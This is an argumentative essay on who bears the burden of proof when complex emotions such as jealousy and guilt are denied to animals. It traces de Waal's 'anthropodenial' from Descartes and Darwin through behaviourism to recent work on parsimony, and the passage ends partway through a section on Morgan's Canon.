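# Who bears the burden of proof when complex emotions are denied to animals?

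## What does the argument claim?

People disagree about whether other animals have complex emotions such as jealousy, guilt, regret and grief. In this debate, human exceptionalism is the claim that some or all of these emotions exist only in humans. The disagreement is partly about the evidence from animal behavior, brains and experiments, and partly about the burden of proof, meaning who has to supply the evidence and what everyone should assume in the meantime. Several scientists and philosophers place the burden on those who deny complex emotions to animals. The best known of them, the primatologist Frans de Waal, called the denial "anthropodenial". Quartz's *What the study of animal emotions shows us about being human*, an article on one of de Waal's books, describes a growing number of researchers who expect anyone who rejects the similarities between humans and animals to prove that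 a sharp divide exists.

The view they oppose still has adherents. Harris and Prouvost (2014), in *Jealousy in Dogs*, note that people commonly assume jealousy is unique to humans, partly because it often involves complex thought. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* describes a widely used approach in psychology that treats basic emotions as shared by humans and animals, but grief, despair and shame as specific to humans.

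### The terms, with a baboon as the example

Between August and December 2021, researchers watched two troops of wild chacma baboons in Namibia, with 16 families and 49 young siblings. CTV News' *Baboon siblings get jealous just like human kids* reports that young baboons often interfered when their mother groomed a sibling, and did so more often than when she was resting. They bit, slapped, cried or gently sought affection. The mother stopped grooming the sibling about a fifth of the time, and turned to groom the interrupter nine percent of the time. The University of Montpellier's *Sibling rivalry among baboons* reports that the young baboons mostly targeted younger siblings, siblings of their own sex and their mother's favourites.

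An emotion is a state of brain and body that prepares an animal to act in response to something that matters to it. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. If seeing the grooming changes the young baboon's brain and body in a way that readies it to push in, the baboon has an emotion, whether or not it feels anything. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, use "emotion" in this way, and add that some species may have no feelings, or very different ones from ours.

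A valenced experience is one that feels good or bad to the one who has it. The baboon has one if watching its mother groom the sibling is unpleasant for it. Sentience is the capacity for such experiences, though Browning and Birch (2022) point out in *Animal sentience* that the word also has a broader sense, which covers any subjective experience, including neutral ones. Many philosophers think that sentience in the narrower sense gives an animal moral status, meaning it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* explains that others can wrong a being with moral status. Someone who torments the baboon would then wrong the baboon, and not only the people who care about it.

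A complex emotion is one that people often think needs memory, comparison, a sense of self or concern for another. Jealousy is a standard case because it involves three parties. A young baboon jealous of its sibling has to register its mother, the sibling, and the threat the sibling poses to its bond with the mother. Some researchers also link jealousy to self-awareness and to theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think or want. That link has led to claims that only humans are jealous, according to *Dogs Mentally Represent Jealousy-Inducing Social Interactions*. The dispute is partly about whether jealousy needs these abilities, so the definition should leave that open. A definition that required self-awareness would exclude every animal without it before anyone had studied them.

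### The argument step by step

The argument against the deniers runs as follows.

1. Humans and other animals share ancestry, brain structures and behaviour.
2. To say that only humans have a given emotion is to posit a difference between humans and their relatives.
3. Whoever posits a difference owes evidence for it.
4. Nobody has given that evidence.
5. So the denial is unwarranted.

The conclusion is only that a person who denies jealousy to baboons lacks good grounds, not that baboons are jealous. To infer from this that animals have the emotion would be to argue from ignorance, which *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) summarizes as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Similarly, if nobody has ever fished a lake, nobody has grounds to say whether it holds pike.

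A defender of animal jealousy therefore needs positive evidence. The Namibian observations are a start, though a youngster might behave in much the same way if it had simply learnt that a grooming mother is in the mood to groom. Shared ancestry could also count as positive evidence if it makes jealousy in baboons likely, but the deniers' failure to prove their case would still add no support.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that whoever posits a difference owes evidence. But a person who says that humans and baboons share jealousy is also asserting something. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that when people are trying to find out the truth, all sides normally owe reasons for what they assert, and no side's position is accepted by default. If they are right, the premise is true but one-sided, because those who affirm that animals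 have complex emotions owe evidence as well as those who deny it.

A defender of the argument can also draw a reply from their paper. Dare and Kingsbury explain that supporters of an established theory often seem to have an easier time than its challengers because earlier researchers have already done much of the work, even though both sides carry the same burden. A defender could treat the existing case for common descent as work of this kind. Whether common descent supports shared jealousy as well as shared bones and hormones depends on evolutionary parsimony, the preference for the explanation that needs the fewest changes on the family tree of species.

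### Denying, doubting and acting as if

A person can affirm that the jealous-looking baboon is jealous, deny it, suspend judgement, or act as if it were jealous without believing so. The argument applies directly only to people who deny that the baboon is jealous.

Researchers commonly suspend judgement by calling a state "fear-like" or "anxiety-like". Paul and Mendl explain that the suffix leaves open whether and how the animal consciously experiences the state. This is a respectable position, but it sometimes needs support. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) count a committed neutral stance as a claim that nobody should hold a view on the matter, which needs support like any other claim. Someone who has simply not looked into baboons, by contrast, makes no claim.

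Doubt can also turn into denial without anyone noticing. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers about eight groups of animals. The less confident respondents were about a group, the less widely they ascribed emotions to it, and the authors infer that scientists who are unsure tend to assume absence. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because confidence and attribution both tend to fall as animals become less like us. But at least one respondent did go from doubt to denial, answering that no animals other than humans are conscious and explaining, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess".

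Dare and Kingsbury observe that a court which presumes innocence acts as if the accused is innocent, without believing it, until the prosecution has made its case. The court does this because it cares more about avoiding one kind of mistake than about being right overall. A zoo could treat its young baboons as capable of jealousy in the same way.

Denials also differ in scope. "No other species is jealous" is a much bolder claim than "baboons are not jealous". A single jealous dog would refute the first claim but not the second. Supporting the first would require studying a great many species or showing that jealousy depends on an ability that only humans have. The argument is therefore strongest against human exceptionalism and weaker against a careful denial about one species, which may rest on evidence about that species.

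The same caution applies to people who affirm that animals have complex emotions. Evidence of an emotion in baboons is little reason to ascribe it to bees, and the researchers whom Zipple and colleagues surveyed drew distinctions of this sort: 98% ascribed emotions to most or all non-human primates, 53% to most or all fish, and about 25% to most or all insects. (The question was about emotions in general, so we can't tell from these figures how many would ascribe jealousy or grief.) De Waal went much further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*, where he says his "personal view" is that every human emotion has a parallel in animals. That is as sweeping as the claim he opposed, and one human emotion with no animal parallel would refute it.

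### Three kinds of burden

"Burden of proof" can mean at least three things in this debate, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

In argument, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts. Aijaz and colleagues distinguish a duty to have evidence from a duty to provide it to others. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, you should have evidence, but nobody asks you for it. If I disagree, you can fairly ask for mine. We both need evidence, but the state of the evidence can mean that only one of us has to present it. Some defenders of the argument may mean only that the case for continuity between humans and animals has already been presented, so those who deny complex emotions to animals should now give their reasons.

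The philosopher Kristin Andrews urges scientists to "flip the null" in *Animal Emotions*, a post that accompanies her article with de Waal, *The question of animal emotions* (2022). She proposes changing the default, which is what researchers assume before the evidence is in, from the presumption that animals do not have emotions to the presumption that they do. A starting assumption may be useful for research and still turn out to be false.

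The threshold for action is how probable an emotion must be before it should change how we treat an animal, and it depends on what is at stake. Aijaz and colleagues argue that if acting on a proposition would be very risky were it false, we should demand better evidence for it before we act. In Dare and Kingsbury's example, a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is safe. The owner has to show that it is, because a fall would be much worse than leaving a gutter blocked. Browning and Birch accept such precautions in animal welfare policy but warn that precaution cannot settle the scientific question of which animals are sentient.

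The history of stomach ulcers, which Dare and Kingsbury also discuss, shows how the answers can differ between inquiry and policy. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence for a bacterial cause in 1983 and confirmed it in a trial in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. The delay was a failure of inquiry, because the acid theory had become a default that only overwhelming evidence could shift. It was easier to defend as a policy for treating patients, since the existing drugs were safe and worked well, while the early antibiotics had side effects.

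Suppose a zookeeper says baboons are never jealous and gives no reason. The keeper loses the argument. A laboratory may still begin its analysis from "no jealousy", because its statistical test needs a starting hypothesis. A biologist who thinks there is a one in three chance that the young baboon is jealous should not assert that it is, but may still be right that the zoo should give it some time alone with its mother, since this would take very little effort.

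### The argument as Kret, Massen and de Waal put it

*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, an opinion article by Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), states the case most clearly. It strictly distinguishes emotions from feelings. Emotions, on its account, are bodily reactions that prepare an animal to act, and researchers can infer them from measurements. For instance, when a person in a lab coat approached rhesus macaques with a catching net, the monkeys' noses cooled and they silently bared their teeth. Feelings are the mind's representation or interpretation of such changes, and remain mostly inaccessible to researchers. (This definition is a little more demanding than "conscious experience", since a baboon might have an unpleasant experience without interpreting anything.) According to the article, most researchers accept that animals have emotions, so the current dispute is about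 feelings.

Kret and colleagues begin their case for animal feelings with the similarity between chimpanzees and humans, who have nearly identical facial muscles and make similar expressions with them. They argue that animals' inability to report feelings is a poor reason to deny them, because people once denied feelings to newborn babies too, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia. They add that it doesn't matter that feelings are invisible, since gravity is also invisible and astronomers still invoke it. This last comparison seems weak, because gravity explains how planets move, whereas Kret and colleagues themselves regard feelings as a consequence of emotional states and not their cause.

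 Put more plainly, the comparison with gravity fails if feelings do no work in explaining behaviour.

Kret and colleagues then imagine a chimpanzee that stares at a snake, gives soft alarm calls and backs carefully away. They write that some scientists, such as the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, would assume that the chimpanzee feels nothing until someone proves otherwise. Kret and colleagues would accept that starting point for a fruit fly but reject it for a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees are our close relatives and we know a lot about them. They expect all animals to have some sort of emotional state, but stay agnostic about feelings in distant relatives such as invertebrates.

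Near the end of the article, Kret and colleagues place a "special obligation to produce convincing evidence" on people who do not separate emotions from feelings and who deny that animals have feelings. Such people are also denying that animals have emotions, despite a good deal of measurement, so it is easy to see why they owe an explanation. The obligation does not apply to a sceptic who accepts that animals have emotions but suspends judgement about their feelings. It may not apply to LeDoux either, since Kret and colleagues acknowledge that he does not say animals cannot have feelings. Elsewhere they make the broader demand that, when closely related species behave alike, we assume similar emotions, and in some cases similar feelings, until someone demonstrates the contrary.

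They also give two kinds of reasons for the special obligation. Kinship and similar brains are relevant to whether chimpanzees have feelings. The other reason is ethical, since people feel less obliged to a creature that they think has no feelings. By Dare and Kingsbury's reasoning, the ethical reason is a good ground for caution in how we treat chimpanzees, but not for believing that they have feelings.

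The article's central example is fear rather than a complex emotion, although it mentions that chimpanzees react jealously when a rival threatens a valued bond. A critic could grant that a chimpanzee fears a snake and still doubt that it feels guilt or regret, if those emotions require abilities that fear does not. Anyone who extends the special obligation to complex emotions has to show either that the species share those abilities or that the emotions do not require them.

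The press version is looser. Leiden University's *Assume that animals have feelings too* reports the conclusion that, from an ethical standpoint, the burden of proof should go "both ways". Massen then says that we should assume animals have feelings "unless proven otherwise". As a single rule, these statements conflict, because an assumption that stands until someone disproves it puts the burden on one side only. They are compatible if both sides owe reasons in the argument while the assumption guides research and the treatment of animals in the meantime. The mention of ethics favours this reading. Even so, the headline refers to animals in general, without the article's agnosticism about invertebrates.

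## How did animal emotions come to be doubted, and what did "anthropodenial" change?

The demand that people who deny animal feelings prove their case is fairly recent. Since the seventeenth century the burden of proof has moved between believers and doubters several times, and for much of the twentieth century most researchers on animal behaviour preferred not to discuss emotions. De Waal coined "anthropodenial" in 1997 to name what he thought had gone wrong. He used the word for more than twenty years, but not always with the same meaning.

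### Descartes and the animal machine

Before René Descartes, most European philosophers thought that animals could feel but not reason. Hatfield explains in *Animals* that they followed Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who held that animals have a soul that senses and moves the body, but that only humans can reason. Descartes rejected the animal soul. He divided the world into matter, which takes up space, and minds, which think, and he counted sensation as a kind of thought. On this view, an animal without a mind has no sensations, and its nerves, muscles and blood produce everything it does.

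Descartes gives his reasons in a letter of February 1649 to the English philosopher Henry More, included in his *Correspondence*. He admits that nobody can prove either that animals think or that they don't, because the human mind "doesn't reach into their hearts", so he asks which is more probable. The one argument he finds for animal thought is that animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours and so probably have sensations like ours. He thinks the arguments against are stronger. Human bodies can move without thought, as they do in convulsions. Craftsmen can build machines that move by themselves, so nature should be able to build better ones. Worms and flies are more likely to be machines than to have immortal souls. Above all, he says, no animal has ever used words or signs to express a thought, as opposed to an impulse such as anger or hunger.

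Descartes therefore accepted that he had to give reasons, and he claimed only that denial was the more probable view. His reasons vary in strength. His argument about worms works only if every mind is immortal, and his argument about speech has little bearing on whether a creature that cannot speak can be afraid. Hatfield adds that a critic could ask why God might not have made lesser minds that can sense but not reason. Descartes would then have had to rely on the claim that his mechanical explanations were simpler.

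Scholars still disagree about what Descartes denied. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, separates seven claims that people conflate, from "animals are machines" to "animals are totally without feeling". He argues that Descartes held the first five, which include the denial of thought and of self-consciousness, but not the last. In the seventeenth century an "automaton" was probably only a thing that moves itself. Descartes wrote in 1646 that a magpie which has learnt to greet its mistress for titbits is expressing its hope of eating. He also told More that he did not deny animals sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. Cottingham concedes that a strict division between matter and mind leaves no room for a magpie's hope, and concludes that Descartes was unclear on the point.

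Hatfield replies that the magpie's "hope" can be a purely bodily state that causes behaviour, and that "sensation" can mean no more than working sense organs. In 1640 Descartes had told another correspondent that animals make the movements that accompany pain in us, but do not have pain "in the strict sense". He also recommended his view to More because it clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill and eat animals, a reason that would be weak if the animals suffered. Hatfield has the stronger argument. If Hatfield is right, Descartes in effect accepted that animals have emotions but denied that they have feelings.

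### Darwin and Romanes

Evolution made it harder to separate humans from animals regarded as machines, because humans had descended from animals. In his history of the subject, *What are Animals?*, the psychologist Clive Wynne, a critic of anthropomorphism, quotes at length from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). In these passages, Darwin finds "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of humans and higher mammals, although he calls the gap in mental power immense. He credits the higher animals with complex emotions, including jealousy, gratitude and magnanimity. He had once collected more than twenty statements of what sets humans apart, such as tools, property, a sense of beauty and conscience, but decided that the collection was almost worthless because the statements were so numerous and so different.

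That record is a reason to distrust the next proposed barrier, but it isn't evidence about any particular emotion. Darwin looked for such evidence in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), where he compared how people and other species show what state they are in. For example, a dog approaching its master may crouch or roll onto its back, and Darwin noted that these movements are as unlike a show of resistance as possible.

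George Romanes, a younger follower of Darwin, argued in *Animal Intelligence* that if certain expressions are good evidence of affection, jealousy or rage in a person, they are also good evidence of something similar in a dog or a monkey. He thought consistency required treating ants and bees the same way, even though their analogy with humans is weaker. By this reasoning, sceptics have to explain why they accept a sign in one species and reject it in another.

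Unfortunately, Romanes relied on stories. Wynne calls him gullible and points out that he used reports from unknown people because they told the most remarkable tales. Goodrich and Allen, who defend anthropomorphism, reply in *Conditioned Anti-anthropomorphism* that many of the least believable tales came from well-known observers. Darwin supplied one about snails passing complex information to each other, and a bishop reported that some rooks had put a jackdaw on trial. Whoever the source was, a rule about reading signs consistently is of little use if nobody has checked the reports of those signs.

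Romanes's friend Conwy Lloyd Morgan complained in 1886 of "a chaotic mass of anecdotal fact and fiction", and he then thought that nobody could know the subjective states of animals. Goodrich and Allen describe how he changed his mind after repeating some experiments on young chicks. He found that chicks partly learn how to peck, and decided that he needed their experience to explain it. By the time he published Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do, he accepted that animals have minds and wanted experiments on them.

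### Behaviourism and after

In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson called it absurd to treat an observation of behaviour as unfinished until someone had worked out what the animal was conscious of. The later behaviourist B. F. Skinner described emotions as "excellent examples of the fictional causes to which we commonly attribute behavior". In Europe, ethologists such as Niko Tinbergen, who studied animals in their natural surroundings, disagreed with the behaviourists on much else but also left emotions out. Tinbergen thought it idle "either to claim or to deny" that animals have subjective experiences, since nobody could observe them.

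This is not the same as denying that animals have emotions. Skinner's remark was about all emotions, including human ones, and Tinbergen ruled out denial as well as affirmation. On these terms, neither a believer nor a disbeliever in animal jealousy could meet the burden of proof, because no observation would have counted as evidence.

In practice, the silence probably favoured those who doubted animal emotions. In his 2011 review *What is an animal emotion?*, de Waal recalls that American researchers could hardly get money to study emotions unless they rewrote their questions in terms of learning and memory. When he described chimpanzees kissing after a fight, colleagues urged him to write of "postconflict reunions with mouth-to-mouth contact". Researchers called an animal "angry" only in quotation marks. Still, he concedes that outright denial of animal emotions is rare. He objects to scientists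 ignoring emotions they had recognized.

Donald Griffin, a zoologist famous for his work on how bats navigate by echoes, reopened the subject in *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976). According to Wynne, Griffin argued that all animal species are consciously aware, but Griffin's claim in the passage Wynne quotes is more modest. He writes that complex and flexible behaviour suggests processes in animal brains that may have much in common with our mental experiences, and that he hopes to encourage people to investigate the possibility. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt, who worked at the same university as Griffin that year, says Griffin also thought that, given evolution, it was simpler to assume that animals have such experiences. But Burghardt thought Griffin had not looked hard enough at why the nineteenth-century study of animal minds had petered out.

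Griffin asked scientists to treat animal experience as something they could study. He did not ask doubters to prove anything, so the burden of proof stayed with believers, but they now had some chance of meeting it.

### The first version: Georgia and Binti Jua

De Waal's 1997 essay in *Discover* magazine, *Are we in anthropodenial?*, belongs to this revival. It begins with Georgia, a chimpanzee at the primate centre where he worked. When Georgia saw visitors coming, she would often fill her mouth with water, mingle with the rest of the colony, and wait for minutes if necessary until she could spray the visitors. Once, de Waal pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. A behaviourist would say that people's shrieks had rewarded Georgia for spraying. De Waal thinks she was up to mischief and realized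 he knew it.

He then defines anthropodenial as blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. The story of Georgia does not show that behaviourists have this blindness, since she might have learnt that people who stare and point are no fun to spray. One could test that explanation by seeing whether she also backs off when a visitor points at her while looking the other way.

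De Waal wants scientists to use anthropomorphism to form hypotheses they can test. If some chimpanzees seem to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food, calling it "deception" helps a researcher work out what would demonstrate deception and what would count against it. He also insists that researchers know the species. A rhesus monkey's grin signals submission, though it looks like delight to a newcomer, and a chimpanzee that runs at another with loud grunts may be greeting it.

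The essay's other main example was in the news at the time. In the summer of 1996, a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. Binti Jua, an eight-year-old gorilla, picked him up, sat on a log in a stream with him in her lap, patted his back, then carried him to one of the doorways and laid him down. Politicians held her up as an example of compassion. Some scientists pointed out that people had raised her and taught her mothering with a stuffed toy, and suggested that she had acted from a confused maternal instinct.

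De Waal replies that Binti had her own 17-month-old infant on her back, so she is unlikely to have mistaken a blond boy in sneakers and a red T-shirt for a young gorilla. He adds that if a man rescued a dog hit by a car, nobody would explain away his kindness by saying he grew up around a kennel.

The first reply is a good answer to the theory that Binti was confused, but her training might have taught her what to do with a small, limp body without making her think it was a gorilla. The second reply exposes a double standard, but the cases also differ in a relevant way, because we can ask the man why he did it and we know from our own lives that people sometimes rescue animals out of concern. De Waal says he doesn't know what went through Binti's head, which seems right for a single event that nobody can repeat. His better evidence comes from behaviour researchers have seen many times, such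 as chimpanzees putting an arm around the victim of an attack.

Near the end, de Waal asks whether we would rather risk underestimating animals' mental lives or overestimating them, and says there is "no simple answer". He then says which way he leans, citing the short evolutionary distance between humans and apes. But in 1997 he did not place the burden of proof on anyone. He thought both mistakes were possible, and wanted people to notice underestimation, which had lacked a name.

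### Consistency, and a word of caution

Two years later, de Waal (1999) wrote about the subject for philosophers in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial*, using the subtitle to call for consistency in how we think about humans and other animals. He had already explained in the *Discover* essay that anyone who is agnostic about the mental lives of animals should also be agnostic about those of people. In the 1999 article, he also distinguished close relatives of humans from more distant species. In the passages Wynne quotes, de Waal says that anthropomorphism should be a "nonissue" for apes, whereas for more distant species human concepts deserve serious attention as hypotheses, provided that researchers maintain their standards of replication and scrutiny.

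The demand for consistency is a good objection to someone who calls a child jealous but won't call a baboon jealous for doing the same thing in the same circumstances, though not to a thorough behaviourist, who avoids the word for both. One could also fairly answer that the child can tell us about being jealous. Andrews rejects that answer and sees no justification for trusting words above other kinds of expression. She is right that we don't need speech to attribute pain or fear, because we attribute both to babies. But words carry information about complex emotions that is hard to get in any other way. A woman can say which decision she regrets and what she wishes she had done, and a researcher who suspects a monkey of regret has to find some substitute for that.

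De Waal sometimes showed this kind of caution himself. In the 2011 review he observes that primates often make up after fights, as do dolphins, hyenas and goats, and that primatologists accepted the term "reconciliation" only after three decades of work against simpler explanations. Reconciliation requires an animal to replace hostility with friendliness, which in humans we put down to forgiveness. He writes that it remains "unestablished" whether other animals forgive, and he recommends an open mind. But he wants to replace Morgan's Canon, and he thinks that when humans and related species respond alike in similar circumstances, the emotions behind their responses are probably similar too.

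### 2016: rejection in advance

De Waal made the word more precise, and the argument more demanding, around the time of his book *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016). In *What I Learned From Tickling Apes*, a newspaper essay adapted from the book and available on Portside, he defines anthropodenial as the "a priori rejection" of humanlike traits in other animals or animal-like traits in us, meaning rejection before looking at the evidence. His earlier term, "blindness", covered anybody who missed a trait that was there, for whatever reason. The new definition leaves out a scientist who examines the evidence carefully and comes to the wrong conclusion.

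He also proposes that the closer a species is to us, the more anthropomorphism helps us understand it and the greater the danger of anthropodenial. With distant species, the greater danger is seeing similarities that are superficial or that evolved independently. Ants have "queens" and "slaves", but we learn little from these words about how ant colonies work. This in effect answers the question he had left open in 1997, whether we should worry more about underestimating animals or overestimating them.

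The third addition is the burden of proof. According to the essay on Portside, science now often starts by assuming continuity between humans and animals, and shifts the burden to "those who insist on differences". The essay gives the example of a young chimpanzee that has the same ticklish spots as a child, pants in the rhythm of human laughter, and pushes the tickling hand away, then comes back for more. Anyone who thinks the ape's state of mind differs from the child's, according to the essay, "has his work cut out for him". The example suits the claim because the two species match in so many details, but it is much easier to argue that they share play and laughter than that they share guilt.

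On guilt, de Waal sides with the doubters. He says in the same essay that when he hears that dogs feel guilty or that cats feel embarrassed after missing a jump, he frowns and asks for the evidence. Dogs do hide under the table after doing something wrong, but he thinks they most likely fear trouble. Here he expects the believer to supply the proof. The kinship rule may partly explain why, since dogs are more distant from us than chimpanzees are, but it also seems to matter that he knows of a plausible alternative explanation. So even for de Waal, the burden does not always fall on whoever asserts a difference between humans and animals. It depends on how close the species is to us and on what else could explain the behaviour.

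### 2019 and 2022: every emotion, and many more animals

In a talk on *Mama's Last Hug* (2019), his book about emotions, de Waal said that every human emotion has a parallel in animals. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he paid special attention to disgust, which some psychologists consider a product of culture. In one experiment, a bonobo approached a row of six banana slices, the last of which lay on some faeces. It ate four and left the dirty slice and the one beside it. De Waal also described chimpanzees wrinkling their noses at the rain.

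The bonobo's behaviour is good evidence that apes avoid contamination, which is plausibly where human disgust began. But people are also disgusted by betrayal and corruption, and a bonobo leaving two slices of banana is no parallel to that. The claim therefore depends on what counts as a "parallel". Axios' *The great debate about animal emotions* (2022) quotes a more defensible version, that all human emotions are "variations on animal emotions". Human guilt could be a variation on an animal's fear of punishment, and so have animal roots even if no animal ever felt guilty. That is compatible both with what de Waal says about dogs and with the view that only humans have guilt.

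According to Quartz, the book also claims that anthropodenial persists because it has helped people justify cruelty. That may well be true, but a sceptic's motives are not evidence about what a baboon feels.

In March 2022, De Waal and Andrews extended the case well beyond mammals in the journal *Science*. The UK was then considering whether to recognize cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, as sentient. They wrote that doing so, for instance by banning the boiling of live lobsters, would mean acting on evidence that emotions and felt experiences are not limited to animals close to humans. Axios mentions one of the findings, that crabs avoid the parts of a tank where scientists have shocked them. The moral consequence, according to a passage in Law in Action's *Should We Boil Lobsters Alive?*, is that if crabs experience emotional states, they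 have an interest in those states being pleasant.

This extension changes the argument because de Waal relied on kinship in 2016, and crabs are so distantly related to us that, by his rule, we might be imagining the similarities. The case for crabs therefore has to rest on experiments with crabs. Andrews adds that hormones such as cortisol and oxytocin, or related substances, play a role in birds, fish and nematode worms, but she thinks an octopus's emotions probably differ from ours as much as its way of moving does. The evidence on crabs concerns something like pain or fear, and none of it suggests that they feel jealousy or regret. The article therefore widens the range of animals without supporting the claim about complex emotions.

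In a separate commentary on crustaceans, *Sentience as part of emotional lives*, de Waal (2022) suggests that sentience probably evolved to give animals feelings that help them regulate their emotions. If so, finding emotions in a crab is some reason to expect that it has feelings too. But this is a hypothesis about what feelings are for, and Kret and colleagues, including de Waal, hold that emotions can exist without feelings.

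### Does anthropomorphism explain anything?

Wynne thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In his 2007 article he argues that words like "remorse" name behaviour without explaining it, and that they refer to private states which science cannot study. He discusses the dog that cowers when its owner comes home to a broken object. He has noticed that puppies do this only after someone has scolded them over some damage, and that a sensitive dog may cower over damage it did not cause. So perhaps the dog has simply learnt that scolding follows broken things, as Pavlov's dogs learnt that food followed a signal. This explanation can be tested. An animal that already has a reliable signal of punishment usually learns little about a second signal that arrives with the first, and one could check whether this holds for dogs and broken vases.

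It is a good alternative, and de Waal came to much the same conclusion about dogs nine years later. But Wynne's observations count against remorse only because the remorse explanation also makes a prediction, that a dog should cower over its own misdeeds and not over someone else's. If the word "remorse" had no content, a dog cowering over something the cat broke would not count against it.

Goodrich and Allen reply that a researcher may use anthropomorphism to explain behaviour, to suggest hypotheses, or to pick out a mental state that itself needs explaining. They say Wynne attacks the first use, while de Waal and the others he criticizes mainly defend the other two, and would explain behaviour by a mental state only after testing. They also object to Wynne's claim that mental terms imply causes outside the physical world. People once thought of minds that way, but most cognitive scientists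 now take mental states to be states of the brain. Burghardt, another of Wynne's targets, remarks that calling something a conditioned stimulus doesn't explain it either.

An old reference work on animal behaviour warned that explaining behaviour by an emotion is circular when the behaviour is the only evidence for the emotion. De Waal replies that a single emotion can have many causes and many effects. A noise, the smell of a predator, another monkey's alarm call or an approaching rival can all frighten a monkey, which may then climb a tree, dive into a bush or scan the grass, depending on the danger. "Fear" connects all of these and helps to predict new cases. This argument works well for fear, but it works for guilt only if researchers can find a similar range of causes and effects, beyond cowering beside a broken vase.

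*Anthropomorphism and its Discontents*, Wynne's response, takes up one of the examples that Goodrich and Allen had recommended, a 2003 study by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that monkeys have a sense of fairness because they refused a poor reward when another monkey got a better one. Wynne points out that the monkeys refused it just as often when the better reward was in view but no other monkey was there. If so, they may have been holding out for better food, which is a serious objection to the study. Yet the condition without a partner was worth running because it tested the idea of fairness, so the episode also supports Goodrich and Allen's point that a humanlike hypothesis can be tested and can fail.

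Wynne accepts that his view also applies to people, which is its most awkward consequence. He had already called remorse "vacuous" as an explanation of human behaviour, and he now agrees that his objection could extend to mental explanations in cognitive science more broadly. Few psychologists would accept this, but it gives him the consistency de Waal had asked for in 1999.

### An error or a label?

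A word for an error is useful if people can tell when someone has made the error without first settling the dispute in which they want to use the word. The 1997 definition of anthropodenial does badly by this standard because it defines the error as blindness, and nobody can be blind to something that isn't there. Before accusing a sceptic of blindness to jealousy in baboons, one has to show that baboons are jealous, so the accusation can't help to show it or to decide who owes evidence. Similarly, a dog owner could accuse de Waal himself of anthropodenial for his view of guilt in dogs, but on the 1997 definition nobody could say whether the accusation was fair without knowing whether dogs feel guilt.

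The 2016 definition is better because it describes how a person reached a conclusion. One can ask a sceptic what evidence would change their mind, or whether they apply the same standard to every trait. De Waal gives an example of uneven standards in his essay on Portside, where he says that scientists speak freely of aggression and violence in animals and object to anthropomorphism mostly when the trait is one we like in ourselves. A researcher who accepts anger in chimpanzees based on their behaviour, but won't consider affection on equally good evidence, is making a mistake regardless of what chimpanzees actually feel.

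Few of the people in this history clearly make that mistake. Descartes gave arguments, though they relied heavily on his idea of the mind. Skinner dismissed human emotions along with animal ones, and Tinbergen would neither affirm nor deny animal emotions. The scientists who doubted Binti Jua's compassion proposed an alternative, which de Waal could then criticize on the facts. Wynne rejects mental explanations wholesale, which is close to rejecting them in advance, but he doesn't do it to keep humans special. The people most likely to have made the mistake are the unnamed colleagues who wanted de Waal to write "mouth-to-mouth contact". "Denial" also suggests that the other person secretly knows better, and de Waal encouraged this reading in 1997 by describing the laughter of crowds at monkey exhibits as a nervous reaction to an uncomfortable resemblance. Used that way, the word makes a claim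 about an opponent's psychology. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss's term "anthropectomy", for wrongly withholding a human trait from an animal, avoids that claim.

De Waal has faced a similar accusation himself. In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, an opinion piece on the 2016 book, Smits complains that de Waal replaces the dogma that animals are machines with another dogma. Smits does not dispute the idea that human and animal minds differ only in degree, but objects that de Waal treats it as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. The complaint overlooks de Waal's skepticism about guilt in dogs and his interest in what would demonstrate deception in chimpanzees, but it is reasonable when applied to his claim that every human emotion has an animal parallel. If a parallel can be as loose as the one between a bonobo's dislike of dirty bananas and a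 person's disgust at corruption, it is hard to think of an observation that would persuade him to give up the claim.

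## Does common descent make shared emotions the simpler explanation?

De Waal's case for shared emotions relies on evolutionary parsimony, but sceptics appeal to simplicity too. They think that if habit or fear can explain an animal's behaviour, that explanation is simpler than one involving jealousy or guilt. Kret and colleagues call this cognitive parsimony, which means choosing the explanation with the least sophisticated mental process. The two kinds of parsimony can lead to opposite conclusions about the same animal.

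### Morgan's Canon

Cognitive parsimony usually takes the form of Morgan's Canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in a textbook in 1894. Under the Canon, as quoted in Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, we may not interpret an action as the work of a "higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, but we need not conclude that it understood latches. It first lifted the latch by accident and only gradually learnt to do it on purpose, according to an entry on the Canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

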